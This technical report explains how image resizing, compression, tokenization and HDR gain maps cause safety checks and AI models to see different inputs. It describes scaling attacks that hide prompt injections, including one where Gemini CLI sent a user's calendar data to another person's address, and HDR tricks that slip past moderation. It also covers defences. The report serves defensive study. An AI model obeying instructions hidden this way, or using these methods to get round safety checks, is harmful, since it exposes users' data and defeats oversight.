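# Safety checks that break when input is compressed, resized or transcoded

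## From upload to model: what happens to an input and where it is checked

Services built on AI models usually screen what people send them. A safety check is any filter, classifier, guard model or detector that decides whether to allow an input or an output. Examples include an image classifier that blocks nudity and a small language model that detects prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document, which the main model then follows as if its user had given them). Before an input reaches the model, other software changes it by unpacking files, shrinking pictures, recompressing sound, transcribing speech and splitting text into pieces. Each step produces a new version of the input, called a view in this report. A check applied to one view can miss content that is present in another, or block something harmless.

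### A photo, a voice note and a text message

Suppose someone photographs a notice board at 3840 × 2160 pixels and sends the picture to a chatbot. The phone stores the picture as a JPEG file. JPEG is a codec, a method of encoding and decoding a signal, and it is lossy, meaning that it discards detail to save space. A messaging app may compress the file again before it reaches the service. The service decodes the file, turning the stored bytes back into a grid of pixels, and then shrinks the picture by blending several old pixels into each new one. Recomputing an image or recording at a different resolution or sampling rate is called resampling. Last, the service cuts the picture into small square patches. Each patch becomes a token, the unit in which the model takes its input.

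As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Vision* guide describes patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so a picture w pixels wide and h pixels high uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Anthropic's standard models use at most 1,568 tokens per picture, and those from Claude 4.7 onward use at most 4,784. OpenAI's guide of October 2026 describes patches of 32 × 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. The table shows how four of these settings affect the photo and a line of notice-board print that is 20 pixels high in the original.

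| Setting | Size the model receives | Height of the line of print |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" detail | 3840 × 2160 | 20 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution models | 2576 × 1449 | about 13 pixels |
| Claude, standard models | 1456 × 819 | about 8 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 288 | about 3 pixels |

Three pixels are too few to form a letter. If a check runs at one of these settings and the main model at another, the text may be readable in one input and a grey smear in the other.

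Resizing also happens where a developer might not expect it. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under the standard limit of 1,568 pixels, but the page would use 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so the service shrinks it to 924 × 1307. The service also converts file formats, corrects the orientation of pictures, and turns PDF pages into images at dimensions the developer does not control. Only the first frame of an animation reaches the model, and metadata, such as a caption stored inside the file, does not reach it.

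A pipeline may also run optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the letters in a picture into text. A text filter can then check the words on the notice board, if OCR has found them.

The voice note takes a similar route. The phone records the sound and compresses it with a lossy audio codec, and the service decodes it. According to Google's audio guide for its Gemini models, in a copy of September 2026, the service downsamples the recording to 16 kilobits per second, merges all channels into one and represents each second as 32 tokens, so a 40-second note becomes 1,280 tokens. Other systems use speech recognition software to convert the speech into a transcript, and the model gets only the text. A system can also combine the two designs, running a check on a transcript while the model gets the sound. The transcript then leaves out sounds other than words, such as the sirens and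 birdsong that Gemini interprets.

Text also arrives as bytes, which software decodes into characters. A tokenizer then splits the characters into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. The check and the model may split the same sentence differently and may accept different lengths of text. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that many guard models inspect text in windows of 512 tokens while the main model takes in the whole prompt, so an instruction spread across many windows can escape the guard.

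### One file, three views

Let x be the uploaded file. The safety check computes c(A(x)), where A is the processing path that turns the file into the view the check receives, and c turns that view into a verdict, such as "allow" or "block". The model computes m(B(x)), where B is its own processing path and m produces the reply. A person who opens the file sees or hears D(x), where D is the path to a screen or loudspeaker. Each path is a chain of steps. For the photo, B is decoding, orientation correction, resizing and cutting into patches, in that order. A may be the same chain, a shorter one, or one that ends in OCR.

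Checks fail in three ways, and the notation separates them.

Views are *mismatched* when what the check receives, A(x), differs from what the model receives, B(x), or what the person receives, D(x), in a way that matters for the verdict. Examples include print that the model can read but the check cannot, and the 512-token window. The check may still work perfectly on the input it receives.

*Lost or shifted evidence.* Processing destroys or alters the signal that the check relies on. For example, some detectors of AI-generated pictures depend on faint regularities in the pixels, which may be lost when an app recompresses the picture, even though it looks the same. This can happen even if A, B and D are identical.

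*Missed content.* The check receives the content intact, but cannot read it or does not act on it. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text, and may do less well with text in non-Latin alphabets such as Japanese or Korean. A check built on such a model can therefore misread text even when it receives every pixel.

A safety check can also fail when it reads the words correctly. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, with the general-purpose model Llama 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky, and gave both models the platform's moderation policy. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults and profanity that the policy defined as rude and that Llama 4 labelled correctly.

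The clearest evidence that missed content is a separate problem comes from models that act as their own check by refusing unsafe requests. In these models, c and m are the same network, so the views cannot differ. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four open-source vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. Their refusal rate for unsafe requests was on average 31.61% lower when the input included an image than when it was text alone, and for two of them, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, it fell below 5%. The models had mostly understood the picture-and-text requests they answered. GPT-5.4-mini classified the answers that were not refusals, and between 83.05% and 97.67% of them, depending on the model, engaged with the unsafe intent.

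The right repair depends on which failure occurred. Running the check on the same processed input that the model receives fixes a mismatch between the two. It doesn't help if the codec has erased the signal a detector relies on, or if the model understands a harmful request and complies.

### Canonicalize before validating

Mismatches between the input a program checks and the input it uses were a software security problem long before they affected AI models. Many kinds of data can be encoded in several equivalent ways, and canonicalization converts these encodings to one standard form. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that dates back to 2006, describes the mistake of validating an input before canonicalizing it. An application should instead decode and canonicalize an input to the form it uses internally, then validate it, and never decode it twice.

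Web addresses are the classic example. The standard that defines them, *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), lets a writer replace a character with a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits. `%2E` stands for a period, and an address containing `%2E` identifies the same resource as one with a plain period in its place. In a file path, two periods mean "go up one directory".

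For example, a server might be meant to hand out files only from the directory `/public/`. A filter in front of it allows a request if the path begins with `/public/` and contains no two consecutive periods. Someone requests `/public/%2E%2E/private/plan.txt`. The filter lets the request through because the path begins correctly and its two consecutive periods are encoded as `%2E%2E`. The server then decodes the path to `/public/../private/plan.txt`, goes up one directory at the `..`, and delivers `/private/plan.txt`. In the notation above, A left the path as it was, while B decoded and resolved it. The filter's rule was sensible, but the filter applied it to a different string from the one the server used.

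Moving the same test to the end fixes the problem. The software decodes the path, resolves the periods, and then checks whether the result begins with `/public/`. It does not, so the request fails.

Order also matters within canonicalization. In the standard, Berners-Lee and colleagues require software to split an address into its components before decoding them, because a decoded slash could otherwise be mistaken for a separator between directories. They also forbid decoding the same string more than once. The percent sign is itself encoded as `%25`, so `%252E` decodes to the harmless text `%2E`, and decoding it again after the check would produce a period.

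Current web software often does this work by default. The proxy server Traefik, for example, decodes such characters and removes the double periods from request paths. But the mistake still occurs. In July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-180* page listed 74 published vulnerabilities that referred to this weakness. One of them, from February 2026, concerned the web server Caddy, which used a lowercase copy of a path to compute where to split the original. Changing the case of some characters changes their length, so the split could fall in the wrong place.

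The rule applies only partly to pictures and sound. Percent-encoding has a standard form that loses nothing, but a photo has no such form, because every resized copy is a different picture and none of them is the correct one. The rule can still require the check to work on the representation the application actually uses, which for a model is B(x), so the check should compute c(B(x)). Anthropic gives developers two ways to do this. It publishes the code that calculates the resized dimensions, so a developer can shrink the picture first and give the same pixels to the check and the model. A developer can also have the service reject an oversized image with an error instead of silently shrinking it. Neither option helps with uploaded PDF files or brings B(x) closer to what a person sees.

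Some steps, such as OCR and speech recognition, create text from images or audio. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, observes that systems commonly treat this text as neutral and pass it to the language model much like a user's own words. A sentence painted on a wall can therefore become an instruction. Schwarz recommends treating all decoded or transformed content as untrusted until a check has classified it again. This requires more than a single check at upload, and deciding where to put the checks involves trade-offs.

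### Failures with and without an attacker

Attackers cause some failures deliberately. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker looks for a δ small enough that D(x + δ) looks or sounds like D(x) to a person, but c(A(x + δ)) differs from c(A(x)), or m(B(x + δ)) differs from m(B(x)). The change has to survive A or B to have any effect, so processing can weaken an attack as well as a defence.

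Researchers usually report such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the effect a study defines as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike quantities. The rate depends on the set of harmful requests, on the judge that decides what counts as success, and on how a study combines repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success. A study that makes one attempt per request will report a rate of about 5%, while a study that makes 50 and counts the request as a success if any of them works will report about 92%. The rate also depends on whether the attacker knew of the defence and planned for it, a condition called adaptive evaluation.

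The opposite error is a false positive, in which a check flags a harmless input. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a check flags. A check that blocks every input stops every attack but has a false-positive rate of 100%. False positives can occur without an attacker. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) examined how OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model since superseded, judged hateful memes. It concluded that separate filters for image and text were overriding the model's reading of the two together. A neutral photo of a Pride parade triggered the image filter.

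Missed detections can also happen without an attacker, because the processing is the same whatever the sender intends. The person who photographed the notice board did nothing to hide the small print, and an app that recompresses a picture does so only to save bandwidth.

In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured how much a change of format alone can affect guards that approve or block AI agents' actions, such as booking a hotel or transferring money. Benchmarks usually present an action as a structured record with a tool name and its arguments, whereas agents that write code often issue the same action as a shell command, a line of text for the operating system. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a program to rewrite recorded actions from one form into the other. They then parsed each rewritten version back and kept it only if the tool and arguments matched the original exactly.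 The user's request, the history and the effect of the action stayed the same.

On actions from the AgentDojo benchmark, the shell form raised the false-positive rates of four of five specialized guards by 21 to 47 percentage points. One of the four, TS-Guard, blocked 29% of harmless actions, up from 7.8%. The rate for the fifth guard, StepGuard, barely changed, and the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, changed by at most 3.4 points in the main tests. The other three affected guards were built to judge whole plans or sequences of actions and did poorly on single steps from the start, so TS-Guard's result is better evidence of the shell form's effect. All five guards received the complete action, but the new form changed the evidence on which four of them based their verdicts.

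The fix followed the old rule from web security. A parser of about forty lines, placed in front of the guard, restored the structured record and with it the original verdicts. This worked because the rewriting was designed to be reversible, unlike arbitrary code written by an agent or the shrinking of a photo from 3840 pixels wide to 512.

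## Resizing and rendering: when a person and a machine see different pictures

The notice-board photo lost its small print when a service shrank it from 3840 pixels wide to 512. Shrinking an image can also reveal something that nobody could see at full size, because many common resizing methods ignore most of the original pixels. People and models can also get different pictures without any resizing, because some file formats store more than one version of an image.

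### Which pixels count

Resizing software works along rows and columns, so a single row is enough to explain it. Suppose a row has n pixels with brightnesses s(0), s(1) and so on, and the software reduces it to n′ pixels. The scaling factor is β = n/n′. For each new pixel p, the software goes to position pβ in the old row and takes a weighted average of the pixels around it:

d(p) = Σ w(u − pβ) · s(u), summed over all old pixels u.

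The function w, called the kernel, sets the weights, which add up to 1. Its width σ is the number of old pixels it covers. In nearest-neighbour scaling σ is 1, so each new pixel is a copy of one old pixel. The standard bilinear kernel is 2 pixels wide and the bicubic kernel is 4, and both give the most weight to the pixels in the middle. The area-averaging kernel is as wide as the scaling factor and gives every pixel it covers the same weight.

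A kernel narrower than the distance between two positions skips pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give the example of bilinear scaling from nine pixels to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six could have any brightness without changing the result. For a whole picture, the share r of pixels that affect the result has the bound

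r ≤ (σₕ × σᵥ) / (βₕ × βᵥ),

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. A value above 1 means that the kernel's positions overlap and some pixels count more than once.

Nearest-neighbour shrinking by a factor of 4 therefore uses (1 × 1)/(4 × 4), or 1 pixel in 16. Bilinear shrinking by a factor of 8 uses (2 × 2)/(8 × 8), which is also about 1 in 16. Area averaging uses every pixel at any factor, because its kernel grows with β.

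Some software widens the other kernels in the same way, a technique known as anti-aliasing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries then common in machine learning. OpenCV and TensorFlow kept their bilinear and bicubic kernels at a fixed width, while Pillow widened its own in proportion to β. The table shows the bound for a picture that shrinks by a factor of 8 in each direction.

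| Method | Pixels used by OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Pixels used by Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64 |
| Bilinear | 1 in 16 | all |
| Bicubic | 1 in 4 | all |
| Area averaging | all | all |

Two developers who both chose "bilinear" could thus give a safety check and a model different pictures made from the same file.

The full-size and shrunken versions of a picture can look very different. If a white picture is divided into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and one pixel in each block is made black, a person sees a pale surface with fine dots. Area averaging turns each block into a light grey pixel of brightness 239 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is close to what the person sees. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15, which determine most of what the person sees. If it copies the black pixel every time, the model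 receives a solid black picture.

The share of pixels used falls with the square of the factor by which the image is shrunk, so the amount by which the person's and the machine's pictures can differ grows quickly with the size of the upload. If a service used a fixed bilinear kernel to shrink the notice-board photo from 3840 pixels wide to 512, about 1 in 14 of the original pixels would affect the result. If it shrank the photo to 1456 pixels wide instead, more than half would.

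### Aliasing

Signal processing explains this effect. Brightness along a row of pixels is a signal, like the air pressure in a sound recording, and shrinking the picture samples it at wider intervals. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. Shrinking a picture by a factor of 4 leaves one sample for every four original pixels along a row, so the smaller picture can represent only patterns that repeat no more often than every eight original pixels.

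Finer patterns can reappear in the smaller picture as false, broader ones. Suppose a shirt has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, and the software samples every fourth pixel without averaging. Each sample falls at a slightly different point in the stripe pattern, and the sequence repeats only after 20 pixels. The small picture therefore shows stripes that are four times as broad, relative to the shirt, as the real ones. This false pattern is called an alias of the original. Ordinary photos of woven cloth or brick walls produce such patterns by accident.

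Anti-aliasing removes frequencies above the limit before sampling, and a wide kernel does this by blurring the image. Blurring takes some processing time and can erase detail a classifier needs, which is one reason software offers faster and sharper methods.

### From camouflage to robust scaling

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) were the first researchers to use aliasing to attack image classifiers, in *Seeing is Not Believing*. They generated pictures whose content changed completely after resizing. In one example, reproduced in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021), a flock of sheep turns into a wolf. The attack worked on classifiers built with popular deep learning frameworks. It also made cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent mislabel pictures, even though these services did not disclose their resizing methods.

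An ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits the way a particular model classifies pictures. For a scaling attack, the attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the target size. The classifier may be working perfectly when it labels the resized picture "wolf", because that picture does show a wolf. Making the classifier more robust to perturbations would therefore not help.

Quiring and colleagues traced the attack to the skipped pixels and tested what happens when the software skips none. They took 600 source photos from the ImageNet collection, paired each with a target photo of a different subject, and used scaling factors from 2 to 10. An attack counted as successful only if VGG19, an image classifier, recognized the target in the shrunken picture and people looking at the full-size picture noticed only the source. Thirty-six participants judged samples for the second condition.

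Nearly all the pictures met the first condition whichever library did the resizing, with the lowest rate, 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. The libraries differed on the second condition. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the factor exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed the target every time, because an attacker has to alter so many pixels that the target is visible at full size.

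The tests also covered attackers who knew which method they faced. To make the attack on Pillow less visible, Quiring and colleagues limited how many pixels could change by a large amount. The attack's success rate in the first condition then fell to 0% for bilinear scaling and 0.83% for bicubic. Against area averaging, two new attacks always produced the target, but only by overwriting most of the source. For the better of the two, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as two pictures become more alike, averaged 8.6 decibels, a typical error of about 95 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. The researchers counted anything below 15 decibels as a failed attack.

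With area averaging, the altered pixels still contribute a little to each average, and the leftover noise sometimes made VGG19 misclassify the picture. Quiring and colleagues therefore designed a filter that repairs the picture before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels that the method will ignore. A median changes little until about half its inputs change, so an attacker has to alter many of the surrounding pixels.

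The filter stopped every attack in the standard test and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. It left the classifier's answer unchanged on at least 98.9% of unaltered photos. Attackers who planned for the filter began to succeed in the first condition only when they could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, though changes to 20% were already plainly visible. The filter ran almost ten times as fast as VGG19, so speed was not a serious obstacle.

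Quiring and colleagues concluded that they could prevent "all possible attack variants". Their evidence is strong for attacks that replace one photo with another by altering the pixels the resizer samples, but it does not cover perturbations that survive resizing and then mislead the classifier. An attacker can combine the weaknesses of the resizing step and the model, so *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats them as one system.

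Repairing a picture silently also leaves the operator unaware that someone tried to manipulate it. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) developed detectors for such manipulation, which an operator could also use to scan existing image collections. They were reliable against attacks on the whole picture, even when the attacker knew about the detectors, and performed strongly when only a small part of a picture had changed.

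### Hidden instructions in deployed assistants

These early attacks changed the label a classifier gave a picture. Vision-language models can also read text in pictures, and many assistants built on them can send email or open files. A sentence that appears during resizing can therefore act as a prompt injection.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security company published in August 2025, showed this on deployed products. A user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, uploaded a picture that looked harmless. When the software shrank it, instructions appeared, and the assistant followed them by sending data from the user's Google Calendar to another person's email address. The team demonstrated scaling attacks on five other routes into AI systems as well:

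- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Vertex AI Studio, a Google service for developers
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent product

Users could not see the instructions. Gemini CLI had no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size original instead of the shrunken picture. In the notation of the previous section, the user looked at D(x) while the model acted on B(x).

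The theft of calendar data also depended on permissions. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to other services through a tool from the automation company Zapier, and the default configuration approved every action without asking the user. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the email, whatever the picture contained.

Trail of Bits recommended that services avoid shrinking pictures and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. A service that has to transform a picture should show the user the version the model receives, including in command-line tools. The recommendation it considered strongest was to design the whole system so that text in a picture cannot start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

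It also advised against relying on a search for the safest resizing algorithm. This seems to conflict with the 2020 recommendation to use area averaging, but the two pieces of advice rest on different tests. Quiring and colleagues tested whether one photo could turn into another without visible traces. A short sentence, by contrast, may need to occupy only part of a picture, and the attacker can choose what surrounds it. The demonstration does not include a success rate, so it shows that the attack could work on these products but not how often it would.

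### How success depends on size

Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured attack success at several image sizes in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026). They combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, and fixed the set before showing any of it to the models. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, most of which newer models have since replaced.

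Each model described the picture at full size and after shrinking, and reported any text it could find. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, then compared each description with the hidden instruction, without seeing the picture. An attack succeeded if the tested model missed the instruction at 512 pixels but recovered it from the smaller version.

| Size after shrinking | Scaling factor | Average success | Individual models |
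|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% | 54.3% to 62.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | about 2.3 | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | about 1.5 | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

Success fell steeply as the small version got larger. Zhao and colleagues present the 64 × 64 pixel size, about that of an icon, as a stress test. It is far below the settings that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their current models. The results at 224 and 336 pixels are a better guide to ordinary use, though a service that passes thumbnails to a model could be more exposed.

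The experiment cannot show whether the scaling factor or the final size matters more, because every picture started at 512 pixels and the two changed together. Shrinking a picture from 4096 pixels to 512 involves the same factor as shrinking one from 512 to 64, but leaves eight times as many pixels along each side. Large uploads could be vulnerable at realistic sizes if the factor matters most, while modern services have a wide safety margin if the final size does. The earlier bound shows that the factor is decisive for attacks that rely on skipped pixels, but that bound may not apply to these pictures.

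Success in this study means only that the model did not report the instruction at full size; a person might still have noticed it. Low resolution can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, which is a separate effect from revealing hidden text.

Agents perceived hidden instructions far more often than they obeyed them. Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages and let agents based on two of the models navigate them. In the baseline condition, the Gemini 3 Flash agent perceived the hidden instruction in 37.33% of runs and the GPT-4o agent in 12.67%. With the study's own pictures, these shares rose to 67.67% and 30.33%. Harmful actions rose much less, from 2.33% to 4.00% for the Gemini agent and from 1.67% to 3.67% for the GPT-4o agent. With 300 cases, that is five or six more compromised runs per agent. A rate of about 4% is far too low to control an agent reliably, but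 an attacker who can place a picture on a busy page may need only an occasional success.

### Comparing a picture with smaller copies of itself

Zhao and colleagues first tried simple defences on a separate set of 100 pictures, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, as the target. Without a defence, 68% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 67% with area averaging, a median filter or a blur, 69% with JPEG compression followed by area averaging, and 68% with random parts of the picture masked. None of these differences was statistically significant.

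These results show the limits of the 2020 defences. Area averaging prevents the small picture from depending on a few selected pixels, but it preserves coarse patterns of light and dark, as any good resizing method should. A message in the coarse pattern would therefore survive averaging while the fine detail around it disappeared, which is probably what happened here. The median filter in this test was a plain 3 × 3 pixel filter, so its failure does not directly show that the selective filter of Quiring and colleagues would fail. However, their filter also targets sampled pixels and would have no obvious advantage against such a message.

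Zhao and colleagues propose a detector, ScaleGuard, that checks whether shrinking a picture reveals new text. It makes nine smaller copies by shrinking the picture to 256, 128 and 64 pixels with each of three methods: area averaging, bicubic scaling and Lanczos scaling. A model transcribes the text in the 512-pixel version and in all nine copies. ScaleGuard rejects the picture if text that is absent from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. Ordinary small print does not trigger it, because shrinking makes print harder to read.

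Two thresholds control the verdict, one for how similar the transcripts must be and one for how many copies must agree. Zhao and colleagues set both using 30 attack pictures and 30 matched clean ones, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5%, then kept them fixed. ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 new attack pictures and none of the 70 clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 61.4% to 24.3%.

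In the second test, the attacker had access to the finished detector and adapted the attack once, using eight pictures that had escaped it. On 40 pictures with new background scenes but the same hidden instructions, ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% (17 pictures) to 15.0% (6 pictures). It rejected 27.5% of the attacks, compared with 40.0% before, and again rejected no clean pictures.

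The attacker therefore made some progress in a single round, and nobody knows how much more they would make with repeated rounds. The samples were also small. If ScaleGuard wrongly rejected 4% of clean pictures, a test on 70 of them would still have about a 6% chance of finding no errors. A service that handles millions of photos would need a much larger test, preferably with posters, screenshots and other pictures that contain text at several sizes.

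The measured success rate also depended heavily on the judge. The main results counted partial recovery of an instruction as a success. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the success rate without a defence was only 15.7% in the first test, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%. In the adaptive test it fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Success rates were lower with ScaleGuard under both judges.

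ScaleGuard needs a model to examine ten versions of each picture, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how long this takes. A service that knows exactly how its own model's input is resized can run a prompt-injection check on that one version, with much less computation. Comparing many sizes is more useful when the later processing is unknown, for example when a platform stores a picture that other companies' agents will download.

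### One file, several renditions

A single image file can also produce different pictures at the same size. Many formats, including PNG, can store a transparency channel alongside the red, green and blue values. The channel gives each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1. To display the picture, software blends it with whatever lies behind:

displayed colour = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour.

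How a partly transparent image looks depends on the background. A logo with black letters and a transparent surround is readable on a white page and invisible on a black one. A pixel with α = 0 is transparent, but the file still stores a colour for it, so if someone erases a phone number by making it transparent, the digits may remain in the colour values. A viewer that applies α hides them, but software that discards the alpha channel shows them. A person, a safety check and a model can therefore receive different pictures if they use different backgrounds or if one of them ignores transparency.

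High dynamic range (HDR) photos contain a newer kind of second rendition. An HDR screen can show highlights, such as the sun on water, that are brighter than the white of an ordinary page. So that the photos also work on older screens, formats such as Android's Ultra HDR and Apple's Adaptive HDR store a standard picture, the base, with a gain map, an auxiliary image that specifies how much to brighten or darken each pixel. An international standard, ISO 21496-1, has covered the accompanying metadata since 2025.

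For a base value B and a gain g, the viewer computes

H = (B + δ₁) × 2^(w × g) − δ₂.

The small offsets δ₁ and δ₂ come from the file. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the screen's headroom, which is the ratio of its maximum brightness to its current brightness for ordinary white. If the offsets are negligible and w is 1, a gain of 1 doubles the brightness, a gain of 0 leaves it unchanged and a gain of −1 halves it. A screen with too little headroom gets w = 0 and shows the base image, and a screen with intermediate headroom applies part of the gain. Since headroom varies with screen brightness and ambient light, the same file can look different on the same phone at noon and in the evening.

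The two renditions normally show the same scene, so software without HDR support can safely use the base image for most purposes. But a safety check that uses only the base image doesn't examine the gain map. In November 2026, Shen, Gong and colleagues found in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* that six commercial moderation services judged only the base image and missed sexual content that appeared only in the HDR rendition.

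Running the check on the model's own input would not have helped, because the models that Shen and colleagues tested also used the base. A(x) and B(x) matched, but D(x) was different. This difference can also affect agents. A user who sees one email address in the HDR rendition may ask an agent to write to it, while the agent reads another address in the base.

### Flatten, strip or compare

The simplest repair is to flatten the file into one ordinary picture and discard everything else. For transparency, the service blends the picture with a fixed background colour. For an HDR photo, it can either keep the base or convert the HDR rendition into a standard picture. The service must then check, store and deliver this flattened picture. If it flattens only a copy for the check and publishes the original, viewers can still see a different picture from the one it checked.

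Software should flatten an image before resizing it. If it resizes first, the stored colours of transparent pixels can blend into their visible neighbours. The flattened image still needs a resizing method that uses all the pixels, because flattening doesn't prevent aliasing.

Stripping an unused channel is a lighter fix, but its effect depends on the channel. Removing a gain map leaves the base image unchanged, and Shen and colleagues note that platforms which discard gain maps or convert uploads to standard range eliminate the mismatch. However, the photo loses the bright highlights that people bought an HDR phone to capture. Removing a transparency channel is harmless only if every pixel is fully opaque. Otherwise it exposes the stored colours, so the service has to blend the image with a background first.

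A service that wants to keep HDR photos can decode both renditions and check each one. This would catch explicit content in either, but would miss two harmless pictures that show different prices or email addresses. Shen and colleagues therefore built a check that compares the two renditions. It first removes broad differences in brightness, which any real HDR photo has, and then measures how well the remaining structure and colour match in each small area. The file's score is the worst mismatch rather than the average, so thousands of matching pixels can't hide a change to one address.

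After setting the threshold on 220 harmless HDR pictures, they tested the check on 600 manipulated files, some with a completely different picture in each rendition and others with only small changes to text. It flagged all 600, along with 1 of 134 original photos from eight phone models, a false-positive rate of 0.75%. At that rate, a platform with a million HDR uploads a day would get about 7,500 false alarms daily, so flattening a flagged file might be better than blocking it. In a further test, attackers who knew the method tried to hide small differences in text, and 1 of 100 attempts escaped detection with the difference still readable.

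## Lossy image compression and adversarial perturbations

The hidden text in Zhao and colleagues' test survived JPEG compression, but many adversarial perturbations consist of very fine detail, which lossy codecs tend to discard. Researchers have therefore proposed compression as a defence that needs little computation. The service compresses every upload, decodes it, and gives the result to the check and the model. How well this works depends on which details the codec removes and whether the attacker expected the compression.

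### What JPEG keeps and discards

A JPEG encoder first converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel (R, G and B) into one brightness value and two colour values:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B
Cb = 128 + 0.564(B − Y)
Cr = 128 + 0.713(R − Y)

People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so most encoders then halve the resolution of Cb and Cr in both directions. This step, chroma subsampling, reduces the 12 numbers that describe four pixels to 6. If a perturbation changes only colour and alternates from one pixel to the next, it largely averages out in this step.

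Next, the encoder cuts each of the three planes into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform describes a block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed wave patterns. The weight of each pattern, its coefficient, is

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16], summed over x and y from 0 to 7.

Here f(x, y) is the value at a position in the block, u and v count the half-waves across and down, and C is 1/√2 when its index is 0, and 1 otherwise. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value. Coefficients with high u and v describe fine texture, and nearly all of them are close to zero in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

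The transform is reversible. Most of the loss comes from the next step, quantization, in which the encoder divides each coefficient F by a step size q, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result, k = round(F/q). The decoder multiplies k by q, reverses the transform, adds 128, enlarges the two colour planes and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

Each of the 64 coefficients has its own step size, and fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones. The table shows the steps for brightness in libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, at three quality settings.

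| Quality | Step for the block average | Smallest step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 10 | 121 |
| 75 | 8 | 5 | 61 |
| 90 | 3 | 2 | 24 |

### Where a small change vanishes and where it grows

With a step size of 16, a perturbation that adds 3 to a coefficient can either disappear or grow. If the coefficient was 0, the encoder computes 3/16 ≈ 0.19 and rounds it to 0, which removes the perturbation. If the coefficient was 7, it would have rounded to 0 without the perturbation, since 7/16 ≈ 0.44. With the perturbation it is 10, and 10/16 ≈ 0.63 rounds to 1, which the decoder turns into 16, so the perturbation changes the decoded coefficient by 16 instead of 3.

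The perturbation survives rounding only if it pushes the coefficient over one of the rounding boundaries, which here lie at 8, 24, 40 and so on. If coefficients were spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 3 would cross one in 3 cases out of 16 and produce a change of 16 each time, so the average change would still be 3. Rounding therefore doesn't weaken perturbations in general, but it does remove them where coefficients cluster around zero, as they do for fine texture in most photos.

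An attacker can design a perturbation that survives JPEG's rounding. If a perturbation may change each pixel's brightness by at most 4 levels out of 255, the squared changes in a block add up to at most 64 × 4² = 1,024, and the cosine transform preserves this sum. A perturbation that resembles random noise spreads it over all 64 coefficients, changing each by about 4. At quality 50 even the smallest rounding step is 10, so a coefficient of zero that changes by 4 always rounds back to zero. But if every pixel in the block becomes 4 levels brighter, only the coefficient for the block's average brightness changes. It rises by √1,024 = 32, exactly two steps of 16, so the change survives compression, and a person would hardly notice it.

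### The defence that hid the gradient

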